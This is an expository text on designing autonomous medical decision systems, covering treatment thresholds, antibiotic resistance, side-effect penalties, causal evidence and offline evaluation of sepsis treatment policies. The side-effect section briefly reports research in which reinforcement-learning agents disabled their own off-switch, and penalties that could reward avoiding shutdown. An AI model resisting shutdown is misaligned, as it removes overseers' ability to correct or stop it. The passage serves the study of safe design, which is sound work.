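In the worked example, treating the patient with p at 0.3 and q at 0.5 gains 5 points, so any further harm of more than 5 points reverses the decision. The designer could look for such harm in the patient's body, in other people, and in the choices that will be open later. Suppose one patient in ten takes another medicine that reacts badly with the drug, causing 60 points of harm. That adds an average of 6 points of harm per dose, so treating everyone loses 1 point per patient. If the system checks the medication record first and treats only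 the other nine in ten, it gains an average of 4.5 points across all patients.

Effects on later choices are easier to miss. A dose given now may mask symptoms a doctor needs for a diagnosis, or rule out a second drug for the next few hours. The system should count these effects even if the patient feels no side effects.

### Antibiotics and resistance

Each use of an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria to spread, which makes the drug less useful to later patients. *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* (Diamant, Baruch and colleagues, 2021) models two doctors who see a stream of patients and know only the probability that each patient has a bacterial infection. Each doctor chooses the probability above which to prescribe, and every prescription makes the drug less effective for both doctors' future patients. The researchers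 prove that if each doctor does what is best for their own current and future patients, the two together always prescribe more than is best for all patients.

In the worked example, suppose the drug is an antibiotic and each dose harms future patients by 8 points, and half of that harm falls on the prescribing doctor's own patients.

| Whose losses count | Cost of a dose | Action threshold | Gain from treating at p = 0.3 |
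|---|---|---|---|
| This patient's | 10 | 0.20 | +5 |
| This doctor's present and future patients' | 14 | 0.28 | +1 |
| Everyone's | 18 | 0.36 | −3 |

A conscientious doctor who thinks about the future still treats the patient at 0.3, because half of the harm from resistance falls on the other doctor's patients. With a hundred doctors instead of two, each doctor's patients would bear about a hundredth of the harm, and the threshold would be barely above 0.20.

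Diamant and colleagues suggest giving doctors less precise information. A doctor who knows that a patient's temperature is 38.9°C will be tempted to prescribe even if the agreed limit is 39°C. If the doctor learns only that the temperature is "below 39", the patient could be anywhere from healthy to borderline, so the case for prescribing is weaker. In the model, treating only the "high" group is stable if the probability of infection in that group exceeds the probability in the "low" group by at least the average probability over all patients. This condition holds when the probabilities are 0.8 in the high group, 0.2 in the low group and 0.35 on average, but fails when they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5.

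The designer of an autonomous system doesn't need this device and could simply set the threshold at 0.36. But if several manufacturers compete, and hospitals compare their systems by the results of the patients each one treats, each manufacturer has the same incentive as the two doctors. The patient at 0.3 also gives up an expected 5 points for the sake of strangers, and may not have agreed to it. The conflict is smaller when the patient is very ill. If the untreated infection would mean a loss of 300 points instead of 100, the threshold with resistance included is only 0.12, and the patient gets the drug whether or not resistance is counted.

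### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so some researchers have tried to discourage side effects in general. Their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If the program is rewarded for reaching a goal and not penalized for what it breaks on the way, it will break things whenever that is quicker.

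Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some extra goals, which can be random. For each one, the program learns to estimate how much reward it could still collect towards that goal after taking a given action, and how much after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is based on the differences between the two:

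Adjusted reward = reward − λ × (sum of the differences, ignoring sign) / (sum of the values after doing nothing)

The designer sets λ to make the penalty heavier or lighter. Suppose three extra goals are worth 10, 8 and 6 if the program does nothing, and 10, 3 and 7 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The differences add up to 6, a quarter of the goals' original total of 24. With λ at 0.67, the push lowers the program's reward by about 0.17. If walking round the crate changed the values by only 1 in total, it would lower the reward by about 0.03. Random goals can work because an accident that destroys something tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including those the designer forgot to mention.

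Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in five small grid worlds. A version that could plan several steps ahead achieved the best result in all five, while an ordinary program wedged the crate in the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. Altering the penalty produced odd behaviour:

- When the comparison was with the starting state, the program blocked a pallet on its way to a person, because the pallet's movement also counted as a change.
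- When the comparison was with a world in which the program had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed.
- When only losses counted, the program disabled its off-switch, since staying switched on increased what it could do.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) analyses a related penalty based on how many states of the world become harder to reach. It considers the same two choices of what to compare with and how to measure the difference. It finds that comparing with inaction one step at a time avoids the bad incentives it examined, though there may be others.

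The method has also worked in a larger setting, though unevenly. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. In the hardest of four tasks, the program caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary program and earned 11% more reward. In another task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers made λ too large, the program stopped moving. The penalty also did nothing to prevent damage while the program was still learning. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed these methods and called the early results promising for some kinds of side effect, but said that important problems remained unsolved.

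More recent proposals change the penalty or its weight. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each step with inaction but penalises only changes for the worse. This is closer to what people mean by a side effect, but the off-switch test suggests that it could again give the system an incentive to avoid being shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks keeping the off-switch working and avoiding irreversible changes above the task itself, and proves that an agent can be open to correction without benefiting people overall. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the weight λ after a harmful result and lower it after safe ones. Their guarantee holds only if enough caution prevents harm.

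Even a very cautious medical system may fail to prevent harm, because a patient can die while it does nothing. Saving a life also changes the future a great deal, so a penalty on change would discourage the system from doing its job. If the system used the comparison that failed in the vase example, it would have a reason to revive a patient and then let the patient die. These penalties also cover only what the system represents, so a system whose model of the world leaves out drug resistance would incur no penalty for spreading it.

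### How far ahead to look

A designer has to stop tracing effects somewhere, and the stopping point can change the answer. In VEST, every defibrillator shock counted as a success after one minute, but 30% of the patients shocked had died after 90 days. Reinforcement learning usually sets a limit with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the value of a result once for every step of delay. The 2019 grid worlds used 0.996, so a result 100 steps away keeps 67% of its value. A result 1,000 steps away keeps less than 2%, so if each step were a day, a death three years after treatment would hardly count.

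Some philosophers argue that there is no defensible point at which to stop tracing an action's effects. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit who spares a pregnant woman in what is now southern Germany, about a century before Christ. Unknown to him, she is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that many ordinary actions change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so change who exists in every later generation. Nearly all of an action's consequences are therefore unknown to the person choosing it. If the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, we have almost no idea which actions are right.

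The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. A patient whom the system saves might have a descendant who starts a war or one who prevents a war. If neither is more likely, the distant future does not affect the difference in expected utility between the system's options, and the system can decide based on the effects it can foresee.

Lenman answers that having no idea about two possibilities is different from having reason to think them equally likely. Assuming equal chances can also give contradictory results, since rain gets a probability of one half if the options are "rain or no rain" but one third if they are "rain, snow or dry". He adds that even if the unforeseeable effects did cancel out, the foreseeable ones would be a very weak reason to act, like choosing between two plans for the Normandy landings because one would spare a dog a broken leg. This comparison is less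 convincing, because if the plans are equal in every other expected respect, sparing the dog is a good reason to choose one, however small it looks beside the battle.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the cancelling reply for cases like the bandit's, where every story about one action has an equally plausible mirror image about the other. She argues that it fails where there are specific reasons to expect lasting effects in different directions and no way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that saves children's lives cheaply. Saving them may affect population size for generations, and people disagree about whether that would be good or bad. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so we are not entitled to assume that they balance.

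Antibiotics are a case of this second kind. Treating early may stop an infection from spreading to other people, but it may also breed resistance. Both effects have known mechanisms, and there is no reason they should be the same size. The comparison matters more when a manufacturer sets a policy, which may apply to a million patients. Over that many decisions, accidental effects on who meets whom will tend to average out, but a small harm caused by every dose will add up.

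So a designer can reasonably leave out effects that are as likely to follow from treating as from withholding, and include any with a known mechanism, however distant. Some of the included effects will have no reliable estimate. If we know only that a dose leaves other people between 8 points worse off and 4 points better off, the total for the patient at 0.3 lies between a loss of 3 and a gain of 9, and expected utility alone does not determine whether the system should give the drug.

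## Showing that the action causes the outcome

So far, the worked example has used an assumed value for q. To find the real value, someone has to show that patients do better because they get the drug. The system can't work out whom the drug will help from an accurate forecast of who will do badly, though designers often start with one because hospitals have plenty of records to train it on.

Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, imagine a model that predicts a cancer patient will live two more months. If the model was trained on patients who had received very little treatment, a heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If it was trained on patients who had already received the heaviest treatment, palliative care is probably kinder. The same forecast supports opposite decisions, so the clinician can't choose without knowing how doctors treated the earlier patients.

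An action can help the people most at risk less than it helps others, as a trial with students shows. In 2017 the City University of New York reminded a randomly chosen half of 25,167 students to renew their financial aid, which raised renewals by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the results to estimate the effect of reminding only half of the students. Reminding a random half would have produced half of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to renew, who seem to need it most, would have produced less than a third of the gain, and reminding the half with the largest estimated effects about two-thirds. A text message is probably enough for a student who is close to renewing, but not for one who has given up.

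Risk is sometimes a better guide to who will benefit. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked at five trials, on subjects from job training to acupuncture. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by the estimated size of the effect worked much better, provided the estimates were accurate. However, the data from most of the trials were too thin to produce accurate estimates, so the researchers had to let the model see part of the outcomes in advance.

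### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the problem by giving each patient two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the drug, and Y(0), what would happen without it. Count an outcome as 1 if the patient escapes the 100-point loss and 0 if not. The effect on that patient is then:

Individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

A drug's effect on a patient is 1 if the drug saves the patient, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it causes a loss the patient would otherwise have avoided. Nobody can observe this effect, because only one of the two outcomes, with the drug or without it, ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and described two ways around it.

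One way to show that an action caused an outcome is to assume that nothing else changed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room was dark a moment earlier and bulbs don't normally light by themselves. If the light had been flickering all evening, that conclusion would be unreliable. A software agent can come close to seeing what happens both with and without a command by running it on only one of two identical copies of a machine, which isn't possible when treating a patient.

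The other way is to compare groups instead of trying to find the effect on an individual. The average effect is the average outcome if everyone got the drug minus the average if nobody did. The conditional average effect is the same difference among people who share certain characteristics, such as age and blood pressure.

Suppose a trial gives the drug to a randomly chosen 1,000 of 2,000 patients, all with p at 0.3. The loss occurs in 300 of the untreated patients and 150 of the treated ones. The average effect is a reduction of 15 percentage points, and dividing that by the 30% who suffer the loss without the drug gives a q of 0.5. But the trial doesn't show that the drug saved only 150 people. The totals would be the same if the drug saved all 300 who would otherwise have suffered the loss and caused it in 150 others.

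Researchers disagree about whether that matters. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that decisions should aim at the individual effect and that combining trials with non-experimental data reveals something about it. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". If 49% of patients with given characteristics recover with treatment and 21% recover without it, treating them all gives a 49% recovery rate, and no other rule using the same information does better. A rule that withheld treatment for fear of harming someone who would have recovered anyway would lead to more deaths overall, as *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) also concludes.

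Dawid and Senn are right that a system that maximises expected utility needs only the average among people like this patient. A designer who gives extra weight to harm caused by acting would also want to know how many people the drug harms, but the data usually only place bounds on that number.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that uses predicted risk to decide who will benefit from an action may do harm and still pass its accuracy checks. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts. But fast-growing tumours are the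 ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

With illustrative figures for 200 patients, the case works out like this:

| | Survivors if treated | Survivors if untreated | Before the model (all treated) | With the model (only slow tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow tumours | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 patients with fast tumours | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
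| Overall survival | | | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination, or how well a model separates people who survive from people who die. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen person who died, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Before the model was used, 120 patients survived and 80 died, which makes 9,600 possible pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 3,500 pairs the survivor had a slow tumour and the patient who died had a fast one, and another 4,600 pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC was (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60. With the model in use there are 10,000 pairs, of which 4,900 are in the right order and 4,200 are ties, so the AUC is 0.70. The AUC rose because 20 more patients with poor forecasts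 died, even though the model itself did not change.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than under the old policy. They prove that a class of models is both. Their proof assumes a single yes-or-no characteristic, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, a new policy that treats only one of the two groups, and an unchanged mix of patients. If the hospital treats only people with good forecasts, and the treatment makes neither group worse, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful whenever people who were benefiting from treatment lose it, however accurate the model was on the old records.

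Few hospitals treat everybody or nobody, so the theorem covers a small part of practice. The danger it identifies probably extends further, because it comes from using the forecast to decide who goes without treatment.

A rising AUC can also be a good sign. If nobody was treated before and the new policy treats the patients with the best forecasts, a rise means that the treatment is helping them. Interpreting the change requires knowing the old policy.

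Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a better check in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 30% did. But engineers usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The retrained model correctly predicts 30%, which makes the case for withholding radiotherapy look stronger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs. A model gives a transplant patient a 9% chance of survival, which is below the hospital's 10% cut-off, so the patient is not put on the machine and dies. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0% chance.

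Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that a mistaken prediction produces no error signal when acting on it causes the predicted outcome. When doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient because of a poor prognosis, the patient dies as predicted, whether or not they could have recovered.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment, then for every group either the treatment stayed the same or the change didn't affect the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions is a little too strong. If the hospital gave radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours, survival would stay at 60% and the forecasts would remain correct, but 100 people would avoid the side effects of a treatment that doesn't help them.

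Routine recalibration can also shut down a system that works. In the worked example, 1,000 patients with p at 0.3 get the drug and 150 suffer the loss. Someone comparing the forecast with these results could conclude that it is twice as high as it should be and lower it to 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.20, so the system stops treating, and 300 of the next 1,000 patients suffer the loss. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that predicts septic shock, where doctors act on the warnings and this makes the warnings look false.

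### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The researchers must still find out what happened to nearly everyone and compare the groups as they were assigned. They usually also assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which is false for an antibiotic that breeds resistance. Signs of a problem are groups that differ at the start, missing results, or patients who don't take the treatment. In VEST, many of the patients who died after being given a wearable defibrillator weren't wearing it, so the trial measured the effect of being given the device, not of wearing it.

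A drug trial gives the designer a value for q, but the system may still choose the wrong patients or act too late. To test a model that guides treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial, which randomly selects the clinicians who can use the model. Randomising patients instead would make the model's effect harder to measure, because a clinician who has seen the model's advice about one patient may treat the next one differently.

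A natural experiment relies on a circumstance that assigns a treatment almost at random. In Wales, people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for a shingles vaccine, while people born earlier never were. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that uptake jumped from 0.01% among people born a week before the cut-off to 47.2% among those born a week after. By comparing people on either side, it estimated that the vaccine lowered the chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth.

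The estimate is valid only if nothing else changed at that birthday. If another health programme had used the same date, rates of other illnesses or vaccinations would probably have jumped there too, but the researchers found no general sign of this. Cut-offs in neighbouring years, when no such rule applied, showed no effect on dementia. The method also reproduced the vaccine's known effect on shingles. These are good checks, but the margin of error is wide, from 0.6 to 7.1 points, and the result applies most directly to people who were close to 80 and accepted the vaccine when offered.

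An autonomous system with a fixed threshold creates natural experiments. In the worked example, patients with p at 0.19 and 0.21 are nearly alike, but only those at 0.21 get the drug. If q is 0.5, about 19% of patients just below the threshold should suffer the loss, compared with about 10.5% of those just above it. If q is 0.1, about 19% on both sides should suffer it. The comparison would be misleading if the system also called a nurse whenever it gave the drug, because the nurse might have prevented the losses.

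An adjusted observational study compares people who got the treatment with people who didn't, and corrects for recorded differences between them. Suppose the drug halves the risk of the loss, from 60% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 patients with severe cases and 20 of 100 with mild ones. Among the 100 treated patients, 25 suffer the loss, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated, so the drug appears to raise the risk. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group removes this error, but only if the severity of each case was recorded.

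*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a study has to assume. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and the treatment must be the same each time. The recorded outcome must be the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of either option, which researchers can check in the records. Finally, no unrecorded factor may influence both the treatment and the outcome. No test on the data can confirm this last assumption, and a larger dataset does not help. Researchers can only calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result, or check whether their method reproduces a trial's result.

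*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 cases in which researchers designed an observational study to imitate a particular trial. The observational and trial results had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.83 in the 62 cases where the imitation was close. Agreement was poorer when the patients differed, when the treatment took time to work, or when the records captured the outcome badly. An earlier analysis, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, found little difference between the two kinds of study on average, but in 17.6% of its comparisons they differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. A designer deciding about a single drug therefore can't rely much on the average agreement.

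A good explanation of why a treatment should work is, on its own, the weakest evidence that it does. For decades doctors gave steroids to people with head injuries, because injured brains swell and steroids reduce inflammation. *Therapy of traumatic brain injury by modern agents and traditional Chinese medicine* describes animal studies in which steroids protected the brain. Then the CRASH trial gave steroids or a placebo to 10,008 patients. Within two weeks, 1,052 people on steroids had died, compared with 893 on placebo, according to *Clinical Management in Traumatic Brain Injury*. Researchers turned to progesterone, which also did well in animals and in two small clinical studies, but *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury* reports that it showed no benefit in two large trials.

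Relying on a mechanism means assuming that the treatment doesn't affect the outcome in some other important way. If that assumption is wrong, only a comparison of deaths will reveal it, as in CAST. A mechanism is more convincing when it has few steps and people understand each one. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed giving mechanisms more weight for gene therapies made for very few patients, where a randomised trial may be impossible. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that the developer must identify a specific abnormality that leads to the disease and a therapy that acts directly on it. The mechanism still isn't enough by itself, because the usual legal standards apply, as McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* notes, though a single well-controlled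 study with confirming evidence might meet them.

### Relying on an effect in new patients

A sound trial shows what happened to the people in it. In the SPRINT trial, aiming for a systolic blood pressure below 120 instead of below 140 cut the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 25%. The ACCORD trial had tested the same target in people with type 2 diabetes and found no significant benefit. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects for Intensive Blood Pressure Therapy* cites a later analysis that attributes the discrepancy to differences between the patients. That is plausible, but ACCORD's nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the lower target had no effect.

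The drug in the worked example lowered the risk by 15 percentage points in patients whose p was 0.3. On a ward where p is 0.1, the drug lowers it by only 5 points with the same q of 0.5, which is not worth the 10 points of side effects. When applying the result to other patients, a designer should therefore use q, not the 15-point reduction.

But q may change as well. Suppose 80% of infections in the trial came from a strain against which the drug works 60% of the time, and the rest from a strain against which it works 10% of the time. q in the trial is then 0.5. In a hospital where only 30% of infections come from the first strain, q is 0.25 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the system should no longer treat the patient at 0.3. The designer can make this correction only if the trial reported the strains separately, the drug works equally well against each strain in both places,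 and someone knows how common the strains are in the new hospital.

Before relying on a trial, the designer should find out whom it excluded, which patient characteristics change the treatment's effect, and how common those characteristics are among the patients the system will treat. CRASH enrolled nobody under 16, so applying its result to children requires further argument. The dose, its timing and the rest of the patient's care should also match those in the trial. Reweighting the results cannot show how the treatment would affect a kind of patient who was absent from the trial.

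### When a trial seems too slow or too narrow

Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials but concede that they are expensive and can take several years, by which time the patients, medical practice and the model itself may have changed. A trial also addresses one question about one group, while an autonomous system may face thousands of different situations.

The objection that trials are too slow is stronger for trials of software than for trials of treatments, because a new version of the software does not change what the drug does to a patient. The old value of q still applies if the update selects the same kinds of patients, but it may not apply if the update selects different kinds. The CRASH trial took five years and 239 hospitals, but doctors had already been giving steroids for decades without knowing that they killed about three extra patients in every hundred.

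Wang and colleagues describe a compromise for patients whom a trial left out. Researchers first check that an observational study reproduces the trial's result, then apply the same design to excluded groups, such as pregnant women or people with several illnesses. This is better than guessing, but a hidden influence could affect the excluded groups even if it was absent among the trial's patients. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest models that predict each patient's outcome under a given treatment, ideally trained on trial data. Policies learned from hospital records depend on the same untestable assumption as any observational study.

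These replies do not fully answer the objection. Nobody will run a trial for every command a software agent might issue, or for every combination of a patient's illnesses. Where there is no trial, the designer has to estimate q from similar actions, and should give a wide range instead of a single figure.

### What the designer should be able to state

The action itself needs a definition, because a decision to treat and a delivered treatment are different things. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates strict use of a model's advice from use that clinicians modify, and treatment that always follows the decision from treatment that sometimes fails to happen. Each combination can have a different value. Before the system acts, its designer should be able to state:

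- what the system does, what happens otherwise, and how often a dose it orders fails to reach the patient;
- the intended outcome, with its date;
- the value of q, with a range, and the patients to whom it applies;
- the kind of evidence behind that value, and the assumption most likely to be wrong;
- how the system's own patients differ from those in the evidence, and how far that could move q;
- what pattern in the system's own records would show that q is too high, and who is responsible for looking.

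## Judging treatment policies learned from past records

A single value of q is enough when a system decides once, but many treatments are a series of decisions, each depending on how the patient responded to the last. The most studied example is sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so far that doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they may adjust both for days. No trial could compare every sequence of doses, so researchers have tried to learn a policy from the records of earlier patients.

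### From hospital records to a policy

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, but a program can't experiment freely on patients, so in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed set of records. Researchers divide each hospital stay into time steps and note the patient's state, the doctors' action, and a reward for each step. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses four-hour steps. The state consists of 20 measurements, and the 25 possible actions combine five levels of vasopressor with five of fluid. The reward is zero until the end of the stay, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

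The program works backwards from these final rewards to estimate the value of each action in each state. Suppose that after the drug, 70% of patients in some state moved to a better state worth 80 points and 30% to a worse one worth −20. Without the drug, 40% moved to the better state. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step:

Value of giving the drug: 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20) = 49.5

Value of withholding it: 0.99 × (0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20) = 19.8

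The learned policy therefore gives the drug in this state. It would do the same if the drug had no effect and doctors had given it to people who were going to recover anyway. Rare actions cause another problem. If doctors tried an unusual dose on only two patients in this state and both lived, that dose would get a value near 100 and the policy would choose it over all others.

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, made this approach well known. It grouped patients with similar physiology into states and ranked combinations of vasopressor and fluid by estimated value. Its developers estimated from past records that following its recommendations would improve survival.

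*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which reports the OVISS study, examined a single treatment decision. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first, and it is unclear when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the rule it learned on the records of another 10,845 patients, most of them at other hospitals. At those other hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and at about half the norepinephrine dose at which doctors started it.

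The reward in OVISS combined death with changes in blood pressure, organ function and other signs. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1, so repeated small rewards could outweigh a death. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights, but that made death count for even less. Murray and colleagues would have preferred a reward in which the points for the other signs could never total more than the penalty for death.

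### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under a different one. The commonest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have done. At each decision, the analyst divides the new policy's probability of the action the patient received by the doctors' probability of it. Multiplying these ratios over the whole stay gives the patient's weight:

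Weight = (new probability / doctors' probability) for decision 1 × the same ratio for decision 2 × …

Weighted estimate = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of (weight²)

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of the same precision. In a dataset of 25 patients, it is 25 if all patients have the same weight and 1 if one patient has all the weight.

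Suppose the records cover 25 patients like the one in the worked example, each with two occasions when the drug could be given. Doctors gave it 20% of the time, and the new policy would give it 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 each time a patient got the drug and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 each time a patient did not.

| Times the patient got the drug | Patients | Weight of each | Total weight | Patients who suffered the loss |
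|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Once | 8 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Never | 16 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 1 | 5 |

Under the doctors, 7 of the 25 patients (28%) suffered the loss. The estimate for the new policy is (16 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 0.0625 × 5) / 25, or about 9%, but this apparent improvement is very uncertain. The sum of the squared weights is 256 + 8 + 0.06, so the effective sample size is 625 / 264, or about 2.4. If the one patient who got the drug twice had suffered the loss, the estimate would have been 73%.

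Longer treatment makes this worse, because every extra decision multiplies the weights again. With these probabilities, each decision divides the effective sample size of a large dataset by 3.25. After five decisions, 10,000 patient records have an effective sample size of about 28.

### How little evidence can remain

Pei and colleagues tested policies on 500 patients who had nearly ten decisions each. A policy trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences from the doctors' estimated behaviour multiplied over the stay. In the researchers' own policy, a language model proposes doses that doctors might give and a second program picks among them. Its effective sample size was 1.9. They also cite an earlier study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

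An alternative, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model to predict how patients would do if a policy were followed from each state onwards. It needs no long product of ratios, but it has little data for predicting the results of treatments that doctors seldom gave. Pei and colleagues used this method both alone and in a "doubly robust" estimate, which corrects the model's predictions with importance weights. The two methods disagreed about whether a policy in the style of the AI Clinician was better than the doctors. On a scale from −1 (certain death) to 1 (certain survival), fitted Q evaluation rated the policy at 0.65 and the doctors at 0.57, while the doubly robust estimate put the policy at −0.52 and the doctors at 0.67. A policy of choosing doses at random received a doubly robust score of −1.5, which is below the scale's minimum.

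Their own policy beat the doctors on both methods, by 0.21 on the doubly robust estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.30. That interval is too narrow because it treats the fitted models as fixed and leaves out any variation from retraining them. The two methods also share the same models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. At a second hospital, the gain was 0.06 and the interval included zero.

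### Confounding by indication

A large effective sample would not show that the treatment caused the outcome, because doctors choose a treatment based on the patient's condition, which also affects the outcome. This problem is called confounding by indication. In the earlier example of 100 severe and 100 mild cases, a drug that halved the risk of the loss appeared to raise it because doctors gave it mostly to the severe cases.

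Off-policy evaluation can go wrong in the same way. If the records omit severity, all 200 patients appear to be in the same state, with a 50% chance of treatment. The evaluation then estimates a loss in 25% of patients if everyone is treated and 20% if nobody is. The true figures are 17.5% and 35%, so treating everyone is better. The estimates favor treating nobody even though the effective sample size is an adequate 100 out of 200 for either policy.

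The best-known result from OVISS depends on the records being complete enough to avoid this. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose care matched the rule with patients whose care differed, adjusting for recorded differences. The odds of death in hospital were lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is an association among patients whom doctors treated without the model, although Murray and colleagues describe it as a projected reduction in deaths if the model had guided treatment.

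One way to test such a result is the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain it away. When deaths are common, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, here 0.9. Its inverse, R, is 1.11, and the formula is:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

So a factor that was 1.46 times as common among patients whose care matched the rule, and that improved survival by a similar ratio, could explain the entire result. Murray and colleagues list several possible factors that the study did not measure, including whether the patient got suitable antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may well give antibiotics promptly too.

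Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit larger than earlier trials suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. But the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.9, which lies within that interval, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The trials also tested whether to use the drug, not when to start it.

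### The stroke registry study

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested more directly how confounding can produce an apparent gain. It used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals to study drugs that prevent further clots. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. A program chose one of six drug combinations in the acute phase and again at discharge, and its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later. Rhee tried five families of learning algorithm and 14 versions of the reward, and used fitted Q evaluation to compare the learned policies with the doctors' decisions.

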